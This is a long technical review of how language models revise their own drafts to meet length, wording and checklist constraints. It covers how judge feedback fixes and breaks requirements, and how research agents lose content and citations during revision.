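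The locally run models always picked their most probable next word, which makes repetition more likely and could partly explain why drafts were repeated even after being marked wrong. However, random sampling made little difference to success. On 60 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 83.3% without it and 83.9% with it. Gemma 2 9B rose slightly, from 36.7% to 38.9%, while Qwen3 14B fell from 18.3% to 13.3%.

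Runs that had already repeated themselves seldom recovered. Among runs still unfinished after four revisions, those with more repetition had much lower odds of later success, even after adjusting for the model and the size of the remaining error. This doesn't show that repetition caused the failures, because a model might repeat itself when it has no workable edit to offer.

### More rounds and a shorter memory

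If a loop gets stuck, two easy remedies to try are running it longer and removing the earlier conversation so that the model stops copying it.

Jiang and colleagues tried the longer loop on 144 runs that had failed after eight revisions, 24 from each of six small models. Twelve had succeeded by revision 32, and 113 had not. The other 19 had filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. Ten of the 12 successes came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had still been improving at revision eight, and two came from the other five models combined.

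To test the second remedy, they took length runs in which a model had repeated a draft and continued each run in two ways. One continuation kept the whole conversation, while the other kept only the task, the current draft and the current report. The figures below give the effect of deleting the earlier conversation, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B (83 runs) | GLM-4 9B (120 runs) |
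|---|---|---|
| Next draft differed from all earlier ones | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next edit went in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Next edit reduced the error | +18.1 | +24.2 |
| Run ended in success | +10.8 | +5.0 |

The deletion changed the next edit far more than the final result. Success rates stayed low, rising from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. With so few successes (nine against 18 for Llama), one of the two statistical tests did not rule out chance.

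On other kinds of task, deleting the conversation sometimes made a repeat more likely. Part of the reason is that if a model returns its first draft unchanged at the first revision, deleting the history recreates the exact request that produced the repeat, and a model without randomness will normally give the same answer again. Across 868 runs on tasks about word positions, sentence endings and sentence lengths, deleting the conversation changed how often the next draft escaped repetition by between −60.6 and +36.0 points. Final success changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and the ninth had only 11 runs.

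Clearing the history is therefore worth trying when a loop has stalled, but nobody should expect it to rescue most runs.

### Word positions, banned words and sentence lengths

Jiang and colleagues ran the same loop on two more sets of 480 tasks. The lexical tasks require certain words to appear anywhere in the text, at given positions or at the end of given sentences. The compositional tasks fix the number of sentences and either ban certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

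| Model | Lexical: first draft | Lexical: after 8 revisions | Compositional: first draft | Compositional: after 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.9% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.9% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.0% | 42.9% | 56.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 47.3% | 65.4% | 91.9% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 50.8% | 71.3% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.6% | 40.2% | 75.0% | 97.9% |

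First drafts did much better here than on exact length. Most of the gains on compositional tasks came within two or three revisions. On lexical tasks, many models improved a little and then stalled. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gained only 2.7 points between the fourth and eighth revisions, compared with 22.9 points on exact length.

One plausible reason for the stall is that word positions depend on one another. If the fifth and twelfth words must both be particular words, inserting anything before the fifth moves both, so fixing one fault is likely to cause another. Including a word anywhere in the text is much easier. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no instruction training, passed 88.3% of the lexical tasks that only required certain words to appear, but none of those that fixed the words' positions or the ends of sentences.

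A model's skill at one kind of constraint is also a poor predictor of its skill at another. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen3.7 Plus by 45 points on exact length but lost to it by more than 22 on lexical tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did well on all three sets, so the unevenness matters mainly to people who use smaller or cheaper models.

### Summaries within 10% of a target

Few real briefs require exactly 120 words. A limit of "about 120" or "at most 120" is much easier for a self-refinement loop to meet because many lengths satisfy it.

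In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) had Llama 3 8B summarise video transcripts and accepted any summary within 10% of the target length. If a summary missed that range, they returned it to the model with the original transcript and an instruction to revise it. The only summary in each revision prompt was the latest one, so the model had no earlier conversation to copy.

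| Target | No revision | After 1 revision | After 5 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 79.9% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| 100 words | 83.6% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| 150 words | 56.0% | 92.6% | 99.9% |
| 200 words | 27.5% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| 150 characters | 6.7% | 18.5% | 61.7% |
| 500 characters | 26.3% | 46.9% | 90.1% |

Llama 3 8B tended to write too little once the target passed about 125 words, which explains the low starting figure for 200 words. It controlled word counts better than character counts, presumably because its units of text correspond more closely to words. After five revisions, the 100-word summaries had perfect scores but still missed their target by about four words on average, so they would count as failures by the standard of Jiang and colleagues.

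A later study shows how much the tolerance matters. *Training-Free Character-Length Control in Summarization with Diffusion Language Models* (Castle, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) re-ran one of Retkowski and Waibel's combined methods with Llama 3.1 8B. The method converts a character target into a word target, writes several summaries, picks the one closest in length and revises it. It came within ten characters of the target for 84.2% of one-sentence news summaries, 59.7% of longer news summaries and 22.9% of scientific paper abstracts.

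This apparent collapse reflects a strict tolerance, since ten characters is only about 1% of those abstracts' average length of 969 characters. The average miss was 45 characters, or less than 5% of that length. That would be a failure for someone filling a fixed space on a web page, but an editor who wanted "an abstract of about 150 words" would not notice it.

Castle and colleagues got much closer to the target length by avoiding revision. They used diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. At each step, their method estimates the final length and adds or removes blanks. It came within ten characters of the target in more than 98% of cases on all three sets.

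### What happens to the rest of the text

A text can reach its target length and keep every required word but still get the meaning wrong. For example, a kettle description could include "capacity", "power" and "guarantee" but give the wrong capacity and state that there is no guarantee. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their required words set a minimum for content and don't measure meaning or quality.

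They later applied stricter content checks to two of their models. When a success also had to retain every named entity from the draft, Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 88.1% to 85.2%, but Qwen3.7 Plus fell from 42.9% to 31.3%. So about a quarter of the Qwen texts first counted as successes had lost a name that the checker did not require, a trade-off that the original score did not measure.

Another check also required that an automatic measure of contradiction between neighbouring sentences not increase. Under this rule, Llama 3.1 70B dropped to 42.1%, less than half its original score. This is weak evidence that revision made the texts less coherent, because the rule counts any increase, however small, and a measure that changed at random would rise about half the time.

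Retkowski and Waibel measured quality more directly and found little change. On news articles with a word target, one round of revision raised the share of summaries of acceptable length from 67.7% to 92.7%. The summaries' overlap with human-written ones barely changed, with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, going from 30.4 to 30.2. In a separate comparison on the video transcripts, GPT-4o preferred the summaries from the revision method 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

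This is encouraging, but the GPT-4o comparison is a weaker test than it sounds. Judges often favour longer answers, so Retkowski and Waibel compared the 100 pairs in each condition whose lengths were most alike. Those pairs probably also needed the least revision. One would expect damage in summaries that had to lose half their words, and this selection makes such summaries less likely to be included.

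The results show a slight sign of a possible trade-off at the tightest target, 150 characters. Average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, rose from 27.4 to 31.3 after revision, but it hardly changed for word targets. Each average covers only the summaries that met the length rule, and few unrevised summaries met it at 150 characters, so the two figures describe different sets of summaries.

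Castle and colleagues asked two annotators to rate summaries of 50 news articles from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. Summaries from the method that includes revision averaged 4.32. Those from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote in one pass and usually missed the target length by a wide margin, averaged 4.31. Different models wrote the two sets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision, but it does show that summaries can closely match a target length and still be rated highly.

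Summaries may be an easy case, because a model can usually add more detail from the source or cut less important detail. Xiao and colleagues tested a related method, which inserts a running word count after each sentence as the model writes. When Qwen3 8B summarised government reports, the method raised the share of summaries within ten words of the target from 6.1% to 47.5%, while the quality score given by another model barely changed (4.95 to 4.93). On general questions, the models sometimes reached the requested length by making the answer worse. If a question needs only 80 words to answer, a model with a 300-word target can do little except pad. Further training on examples that included the count let the models control length without making their answers worse.

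### When the length rule contradicts another rule

Some briefs accidentally force a trade-off because their requirements conflict. In one example from ConInstruct, an email must have exactly five paragraphs of at least 80 words each, but no more than 300 words in total. Five paragraphs of that length need at least 400 words, so the useful response is to point out the conflict to the person who wrote the brief.

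Models often don't point out conflicts in their instructions. When He et al. added one or two contradictory constraints to instructions, GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it raised the problem only 45% of the time. Both models were good at spotting conflicts when asked directly whether an instruction contained any.

When a prompt told GPT-4o to look for conflicts first, it requested clarification for 96% of the contradictory instructions, but also for 40% of the instructions without a contradiction.

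He and colleagues tested instructions with conflicting constraints on content, keywords and phrases. When models did answer these instructions, they were more likely to satisfy a constraint when it came later in the instruction. In a revision loop, the newest feedback comes after the original brief, so a model might favour the latest complaint over an older requirement, although the study tested only single answers.

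## Counting the instructions that a revision fixes and breaks

The feedback in the exact-length experiments was always right, but a judge can be wrong. A model that acts on a mistaken complaint may break something that was fine. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured this by counting the constraints each revision fixed and those it broke.

### Five kinds of feedback on the same drafts

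Two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote the drafts in answer to prompts from IFEval, a public test whose instructions a program can check, such as "use no commas" or a minimum number of words. The 1,080 responses had to follow 1,664 instructions in total, and they followed 84% of them before revision. Each model then revised its own responses once. The table shows the results under five kinds of feedback. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and any response it found no fault with stayed unchanged.

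| Feedback on the draft | Fixed | Broken | Constraints met afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to revise | 98 | 56 | 87% |
| Blind judge, which read the response but not the instruction | 90 | 331 | 70% |
| Informed judge, which read both | 128 | 64 | 88% |
| Informed judge limited to naming constraints by label | 93 | 78 | 85% |
| Perfect list of failed constraints, from the checker | about 111 | 13 | 90% |

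(The numbers fixed in the last three rows follow from the published net changes.)

The five kinds of feedback led to fairly similar numbers of repaired constraints, but the number of broken constraints varied far more. With the blind judge's reports, the models broke almost six times as many constraints as they did with no report, even though they still had the original instruction. These revisions broke 331 constraints, and only about 266 were unmet to begin with, so even fixing all 266 would have left more constraints unmet than before.

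The blind judge reported many defects, reaching the limit of 12 per report on 397 of the 1,080 responses. Of the 331 constraints that the models broke, the judge had wrongly flagged 185. It had not mentioned the other 146, so the models broke those while editing something else. Those 146 are more than twice the total number of constraints that the models broke when revising with no report.

When the blind judge wrongly flagged a constraint that the draft already met, the revision was only 1.3 times as likely to break it as to break a met constraint the judge had left alone. For the informed judge the ratio was 2.8. A bad report therefore seems to do much of its harm by prompting a large rewrite, which also breaks constraints the judge had not flagged. When Kumar and colleagues had the models act only on the blind judge's most severe complaint, the loss shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8.

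A judge that does not know the task at all is less realistic than one that reads the user's request but not the standing rules a company has given its chatbot. To imitate the second kind, Kumar and colleagues removed every requirement about format, length or wording from the request before showing it to the judge. On a subset of 300 responses, the revisions fixed 28 constraints and broke 66, a loss of 8.0 points. Telling the models only to revise gained 5.9 points on the same responses. Two repeats of the experiment gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4 points.

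The judge was useful even with an incomplete list of constraints. In a separate run on the subset, the loop lost 12.0 points when the judge had none of the constraints, gained 4.2 when it had a random 63% of them, and gained 4.8 when it had them all.

Even so, the informed judge beat "just revise" by only 1.3 points on the full set, and it did slightly worse on the subset. Giving the reviser only a score from 1 to 5 also did worse than giving it no report, with a gain of 3.6 points against 5.9. If the reviser can reread the instruction, these results give little reason to use this particular judge.

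### Forecasting three rounds from one

These counts are what the two-rate formula needs. At the start, about 1,398 constraints were met and 266 were not. For the blind judge, the rates are

- c = 90 ÷ 266 = 33.8%
- g = 331 ÷ 1,398 = 23.7%

and the limit is 0.338 ÷ (0.338 + 0.237), or about 59%. If both rates stayed the same, a long loop with the blind judge would end with three in five constraints met.

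Kumar and colleagues ran three rounds on the 300-response subset, which initially met 85.1% of the constraints. The forecasts below begin from that figure and use the rates from the single round on all 1,080 responses.

| Feedback | Correction rate | Break rate | Limit | Forecast after 3 rounds | Observed after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 4.0% | 90.2% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| Blind judge | 33.8% | 23.7% | 58.8% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
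| Informed judge | 48.1% | 4.6% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| Perfect list | 41.7% | 0.9% | 97.8% | 95.4% | 93.1% |

The formula predicts the correct direction in all four cases and is within about two and a half points in three of them. In the fourth, the blind judge, its forecasts are far too low. It predicts a fall to 70.0%, 63.6% and 60.8%, while the observed share fell to 73.1%, 70.6% and 68.3%.

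Part of that error comes from using a different set of responses, since the subset did better in the first round too. The rest suggests that the rates changed. If the correction rate stayed at 33.8%, the break rate must have been about 20% in the first round and 16% to 17% in the next two. It may have fallen because the first round broke the constraints that are easy to break by accident and left the others. A stray comma breaks "use no commas", for example, but a model is unlikely to switch out of English by accident. The pass rates can't confirm that the break rate fell, because a rising correction rate would produce the same totals.

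The forecast is too optimistic with the perfect list. The second and third rounds gained only 1.0 and 0.5 points, as one would expect if the first round had already fixed the easy faults.

The close match for "no report" is partly luck. The formula predicts a steady rise, but only the first extra round helped these models. The observed share jumped to about 91% after that round and was about a percentage point lower after the third.

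### The same loop on questions and arithmetic

Kumar and colleagues repeated the one-round experiment with Llama 3.1 8B as the reviser, using 300 factual questions from the HaluEval dataset and 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. For the factual questions, the blind judge saw the question and answer but not the source material. For the arithmetic problems, it saw the worked solution but not the problem.

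| Feedback | Right answers, factual questions | Right answers, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 77% | 88% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 74% | 69% |
| Blind judge | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 78% | 86% |
| Perfect report that the answer is wrong | 81% | 91% |

"Just revise" had been nearly the best option, but on arithmetic it was the worst. Llama broke 69 of its 265 right solutions and fixed 11 of its 35 wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues offer the interpretation that a model can check a writing instruction by rereading it, but has nothing further to consult when checking a finished solution. A bare request to revise also hints at a mistake, which may have mattered too, and seemed to be a problem in the older experiments by Huang and colleagues.

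When most first-draft answers are right, revision can lower the score even if it fixes a large share of the wrong ones and breaks a small share of the right ones. On arithmetic, with the informed judge's reports, Llama fixed 23 of 35 wrong solutions (66%) and broke 29 of 265 right ones (11%), so it finished with six fewer right answers.

The perfect report broke no right answers on either set, which was almost guaranteed because it triggered a revision only when the answer was wrong.

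On the factual questions, the loss was 3.7 points with the blind judge's reports and 3.0 points with no report, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest evidence that these reports are worse than none therefore comes only from IFEval.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the blind version lost 9.2 points on the IFEval subset, 7.3 on the factual questions and 3.7 on arithmetic, while the informed version gained 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7. Two more runs of each version moved the scores in the same directions. The harm from a blind judge is therefore probably not specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the informed judge's weak results may well be.

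### Predictions that failed

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 37 numbered predictions before running the experiments to test them. The predictions covered much more than revision, and many had several parts, making 83 separate claims. Of the 81 claims they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the record in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers can't verify that the predictions came first. But they are probably not hiding much, since they report missing most of their own targets.

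Several of the misses concern the revision loop:

- They expected fixed labels to produce less damage than free-text complaints. The labels led to 78 broken constraints against 64.
- They expected a gain of at least three points from asking the judge whether the response met every constraint instead of whether it was good. The judge made fewer false complaints, but the result was about one point worse, which is within chance.
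- On the factual questions, they expected the blind judge to finish at least five points below no report. The gap was 0.7.
- They predicted a full ranking of the five kinds of feedback, and it was wrong. It placed the blind judge above no report, while another of their predictions placed it level or below, so one of the two had to fail.

After the ranking failed, they looked at the data again and proposed that the precision of the feedback, meaning the share of complaints that are correct, determines how much a loop gains. They then predicted that the same would be true for the factual questions and arithmetic, and it was. But the test was weak because it ranked only three kinds of feedback. A random order would be right one time in six, and the perfect report was almost certain to come first.

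Precision also can't be the whole explanation. By a rough automatic count, the informed judge's free-text reports on the subset flagged about half of the constraints that the drafts already met, but in the full experiment the revisions broke fewer than 5% of met constraints. The revisions must have left most of the false complaints unaddressed, or addressed them without breaking the constraints.

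### Repeated repair of code instructions

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) reports much better results from repeated revision. In its tasks, the model must follow rules about how to write a program, such as a naming style, a return type or a particular data structure. Whenever the code failed, the model received its previous code, the original request and the rule it had missed.

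| Model | First attempt | After 1 repair | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0% | 71.2% | 76.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 78.6% |

The study did not count what revisions broke, and its design left very little that they could break. It sent only failing programs back for repair, so a success could never turn into a failure. The starting scores are also identical to the two models' averages on the benchmark's 1,526 single-constraint tasks, which suggests that the repair experiment used those tasks. If so, each program sent for repair had already failed its only constraint. A revision could still stop the program from working, but the score measures only whether the constraint is met.

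With the break rate held at zero, the two-rate formula predicts steady improvement. Both models fixed about 22% of their failures in the first round, and at that rate each would have reached about 86% after four rounds. They fell short because the correction rate dropped to 6% for Claude and under 5% for GPT-4o by the last round.

Some of the gain may come from errors by GPT-4-Turbo, which judged the constraints that a program could not check, such as readability. The loop stops once a response is judged to pass, so it keeps mistaken passes but retries after mistaken fails, which tends to push the score up.

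The same benchmark has tasks with up to four constraints on data structures, which the models attempted without repair. GPT-4o met every requirement in 54.5% of tasks with one constraint and 18.8% of tasks with four. A repair loop on the four-constraint tasks would have tested directly whether fixing one constraint breaks another.

### How constraints compete in a first draft

One requirement can also interfere with another outside revision. To show this, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had solved, described features of its correct answers, and added those features to the prompts as constraints. For instance, if the model had solved a problem with two linear equations, the new prompt might require that method. Each prompt received five constraints, one each on length, keywords,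 style, method and structure.

The model's first answer therefore proves that the requirements are compatible, apart from occasional errors in describing it (a manual check found that 195 of 200 constraints fitted). Any failure is avoidable. The models failed anyway:

| Model | Mathematics | Questions needing several facts | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
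| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.9% | 78.9% | 61.2% | 77.7% |

These figures are the share of previously solved problems that each model solved again. Qi and colleagues call this measure SustainScore.

The constraints caused only part of the drop. A model solves some problems by luck, and almost any change to the prompt will make it fail a few of them. Qi and colleagues tested this on mathematics by padding the prompt to the same length without adding constraints. Six models then kept 94.6% of their successes on average, compared with 89.4% when the prompt contained constraints. They describe the effect of length as negligible, but it accounts for about half of the loss. They did not run this control on other tasks, so it is unknown how much of GPT-4.1 mini's collapse on code is due to the constraints.

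Some failures were also less serious than they seemed. Qi and colleagues read 50 failures and found two main kinds: faulty reasoning, and answers whose core solution was right but which lacked a unit, had the wrong format or missed a boundary case.

A test that scores only the constraints would miss all of this. When Qi and colleagues required between one and 16 keywords in mathematics answers, eight models satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the loss in accuracy came with the first five keywords.

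### Thinking first helps some constraints and hurts others

Many recent models can write private reasoning before they answer. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five Qwen3 models on the 541 IFEval prompts with this feature on and off. The share of prompts on which a model met every constraint was 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points lower with reasoning on.

The average changes were small, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. For Qwen3 14B, reasoning turned 4.8% of all prompts from fail to pass and 5.4% from pass to fail. That means it fixed about 20% of the failures and broke about 7% of the passes. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the model was already passing three-quarters of the prompts.

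Reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on constraints that need planning across the whole answer, such as total length or how often a letter appears. It lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points on constraints that a single slip can break, such as avoiding commas, writing only in lower case or ending with an exact phrase.

Senthil Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in that family is partly a result of that choice. Better evidence comes from four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, which were tested after the groups were fixed. All four improved by 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning constraints and got worse by 5.3 to 9.6 points on precise ones.

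Longer answers explain much of Qwen3's loss on precise constraints. Reasoning sometimes lengthened its answers, which made a stray comma more likely. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss was only 1.6 to 2.3 points.

### Several constraints over a conversation

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), the most recent broad test of this ability, is closer to how people use a chatbot. Each conversation has four to ten user messages, and the user states one to three checkable constraints along the way. The model writes only the last reply, which must meet all the constraints.

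One of their examples happens to be a revision. A user asked for a poem in which an explanation follows each quoted word, and later added that the last word of each sentence must begin the next. The draft in the conversation obeyed both rules. The user then asked for one more version that "feels timeless and elegant". Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", which broke the second rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept both rules, so the request did not require breaking either.

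Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the 14 models, but it met every constraint in only 48.4% of the 1,245 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 31.5%, and the average was 25.1%. Success fell as the constraints accumulated:

| Constraints in the task | All met, average of 14 models | All met, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 31.6% |

Forgetting does not seem to explain the missed constraints. Models met constraints from the first message about as often as those from the last, and ten-message conversations were no harder than four-message ones. As constraints were added, models became more likely to miss at least one, but each constraint was no harder to meet.

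Reasoning helped here, unlike in the Qwen3 experiment. It raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% but made its responses more than seven times as long, counting the reasoning. This may be partly because the models are newer. The constraints also differ. Many of them require counting or arranging words across the whole reply, a kind of task that reasoning helped with before.

Xu and colleagues also wrote 1,471 tasks with requirements that were less mechanical, such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience, and had three language models judge the replies. The 14 models met 90.6% of these requirements. But because each task had nearly seven requirements, the models met all of them in only 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks, depending on the model.

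The best models reached 99% in the loop run by Jiang and colleagues, far above the scores of 25% and 48% in the conversation test. The main difference is that the models in the loop had up to nine attempts and received an exact report after each miss, while those in the conversation test had one attempt and no report. On the first draft in the loop, even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 5.2% of the tasks, far below any score in the table above.

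Some of the conversation constraints are also very hard. One asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed it in all 369 of their attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31. The difference in models matters too, since Xu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and the loop used the newer Claude Opus 5.

Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 produced at least one successful reply in up to eight tries, so impossible tasks are not the explanation. That standard is much easier to meet than success on the first try. A model with a 30% chance on each independent try will succeed at least once in eight tries 94% of the time, but without a checker the user would not know which reply to keep.

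## Revising long answers and research reports graded by checklist

A program can count commas but can't tell whether a legal essay raises the right defence, so for long answers researchers usually prepare a checklist for each question and have a judge mark every item. These marks are less certain than a word count, but comparing them before and after a revision still shows which items the revision fixed and which it broke.

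### Exam questions with ten things to get right

*RefineBench*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields. About a third are math problems, and others come from the California bar exam and from essay exams set by South Korean universities. Each problem averages about ten yes-or-no checklist items. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and its verdicts matched human experts' verdicts 90% of the time.

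Each of 34 models had up to five turns, one for a first answer and up to four for revisions. In the self-refinement condition, the prompt told the model to keep refining its answer, or to stop if nothing was left to improve. In the guided condition, the prompt listed the checklist items that the last answer had failed, reworded as requests. The table shows joint success, the percentage of problems on which a model met every item.

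| Model | First answer | Self-refinement, turn 5 | Guided, turn 2 | Guided, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Of the 34 models, none gained more than 2.6 points overall from self-refinement, but 11 scored above 90% with guidance. Self-refinement helped some models more in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

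The models also stopped too early. Most declared their answer finished around the third or fourth turn on average, although even the best model had met the whole checklist on fewer than a third of the problems. Continuing longer might not have helped, since the models that kept going longest tended to have the lowest scores.

Joint success can also rise while the share of individual items met falls. Claude Sonnet 4's joint success rose from 15.4% to 16.2%, but the share of items it met fell from 60.7% to 56.8%. It completed a few answers that were nearly right and lost items elsewhere. Of the 34 models, 21 met a smaller share of items at the end than at the start, including all 13 without a built-in reasoning stage.

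Most of DeepSeek-R1's losses came in its second revision, when it fixed 14% of the unmet items and broke 43% of the met ones. In its first revision, it fixed 2.6% and broke 5.7%. Some of these losses may be due to the grading method. The grading prompt includes only the newest reply, so a model that confirms its previous solution without repeating it could fail items that the solution had met.

### What the checklist gives away

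The models had trouble finding their own faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B made large gains once they could see the checklist, mostly in the first revision. Guided refinement, which also listed the failed items, raised the two models' scores by about another 20 points. In another experiment, the prompt included only half of the checklist, and the models fixed most of the items in that half but made little progress on the rest.

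This test makes revision easier than feedback from most human reviewers would, because some checklist items contain the answer. One ecology problem in *RefineBench* asks which three of eight entries are correct, and an item on its checklist states in brackets that they are 1, 4 and 8. A model that reads this item no longer has to work out what it got wrong.

The model also saw the checklist only after writing its first answer. Huang and colleagues found that part of Self-Refine's gain on constrained generation disappeared once the first instruction stated the whole task. The same could be true here, but testing it would require giving the model the checklist before it writes its first answer.

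### Research agents that lose what they had

A deep research agent searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations from what it finds. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five such agents could revise a report without making it worse. Two were commercial products, from OpenAI and Perplexity. The others were LangChain's Open Deep Research, which ran mainly on GPT-4.1-mini, and two open models, Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu.

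Their test suite, MR DRE, takes 266 questions from three existing collections, which average between 13 and 26 criteria per question. Each agent wrote a report and then revised it after one of three messages:

- **Self-reflection:** "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."
- **Content request:** a conversational request for one thing that the report lacked, which GPT-4.1-mini wrote from an unmet criterion.
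- **Format request:** a change of presentation, such as a glossary or a short summary at the top, that should leave the content alone.

GPT-4.1-mini also graded the reports on four measures:

- coverage = the weighted average score on the question's criteria, where each scores 0, 0.5 or 1
- citation faithfulness = claims that their cited sources support ÷ claims with a citation
- groundedness = claims that their cited sources support ÷ all claims
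- presentation = the share of ten yes-or-no questions about structure and style that the report passes

The break rate is the share of criteria with at least partial credit whose score went down, so a drop from full to half credit counts as a break.

The agents were good at doing what the feedback asked. They fully met 90% to 94% of the content requests and followed 86% to 99% of the format requests. But they also broke a large share of what the reports had covered before:

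| Agent | Self-reflection | Content request | Format request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 14.9% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 19.8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 20.5% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 8.5% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 9.9% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 21.5% |
| DR Tulu | 11.4% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 16.3% |

The headline finding of *Beyond Single-shot Writing* is that agents damage 16% to 28% of earlier content. Each figure in that range is one agent's average over three very different feedback messages. For content requests, the most ordinary kind of feedback, the average across agents is just over 31%.

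One added criterion can't make up for that damage. Suppose a report covers 12 of 20 criteria. An agent that grants the request gains one criterion but, at a 31% break rate, damages nearly four. After content requests, every agent except DR Tulu lost coverage on all three collections, by between 0.9 and 11.5 points. The losses were limited because some damaged criteria kept half their credit, and because a rewrite can happen to cover a criterion nobody had mentioned. Chen and colleagues did not count those accidental gains, so their figures don't give a full correction rate.

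The format requests are the clearest evidence of avoidable breakage, because the agents had no reason to remove content. Coverage still fell for every agent on every collection, by 1.0 to 16.2 points. In one example, the only feedback on a report about the software company Palantir was to vary the sentence lengths more. The revised version had livelier sentences, but it was missing a paragraph from the original.

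Self-reflection caused the least breakage. Chen and colleagues suggest that a specific request prompts more aggressive editing, which affects unrelated passages. But self-reflection also rarely helped, and only LangChain's agent gained coverage from it, by 3.6 points on average.

### Better presentation and no citations

Citations also got worse, drastically so for Sonar. After self-reflection, 68% of its reports contained no citations. The average number of claims that a cited source supported fell from 96 to 9, and citation faithfulness fell by 56 to 67 points, depending on the collection. Most of the fall in faithfulness is probably due to missing citations rather than wrong ones. If a report without citations scores zero, losing them in 68% of reports would take about 50 points off an average of 75.

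The same revisions raised Sonar's presentation score by 2.5 to 6.0 points, so anyone who judged the new reports only by their structure and style would have thought them better. The agent could have improved the presentation and kept the citations, since the previous draft already contained them.

Other agents lost fewer citations, and for different reasons. After content requests, OpenAI's reports had fewer citations and fewer supported claims, and their faithfulness fell by 10 to 17 points. LangChain's agent wrote slightly more claims but supported fewer of them. DR Tulu's citations were the most stable, with a fall of 4 to 6 points. (Tongyi's model has no training in writing citations, so it has no score here.)

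### More rounds or a longer list

Chen and colleagues next ran up to three revisions on 75 of the questions, making one new content request each time. They compared each agent with an ideal reviser that fulfills every request and breaks nothing. By the fourth version of the report, OpenAI's agent was 9% behind this ideal and Sonar was 26% behind. Sonar and Tongyi made little or no progress, while the other three improved gradually as their average break rate fell from 33% to 21%.

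Some of the lost content had been requested in earlier feedback. After its first revision, Sonar met 90% of the requests it had received so far. By the fourth version it met only 66%, although the conversation still contained all the earlier feedback. It still met about nine in ten of the newest requests, so a user who checked only the latest one would not have noticed the decline.

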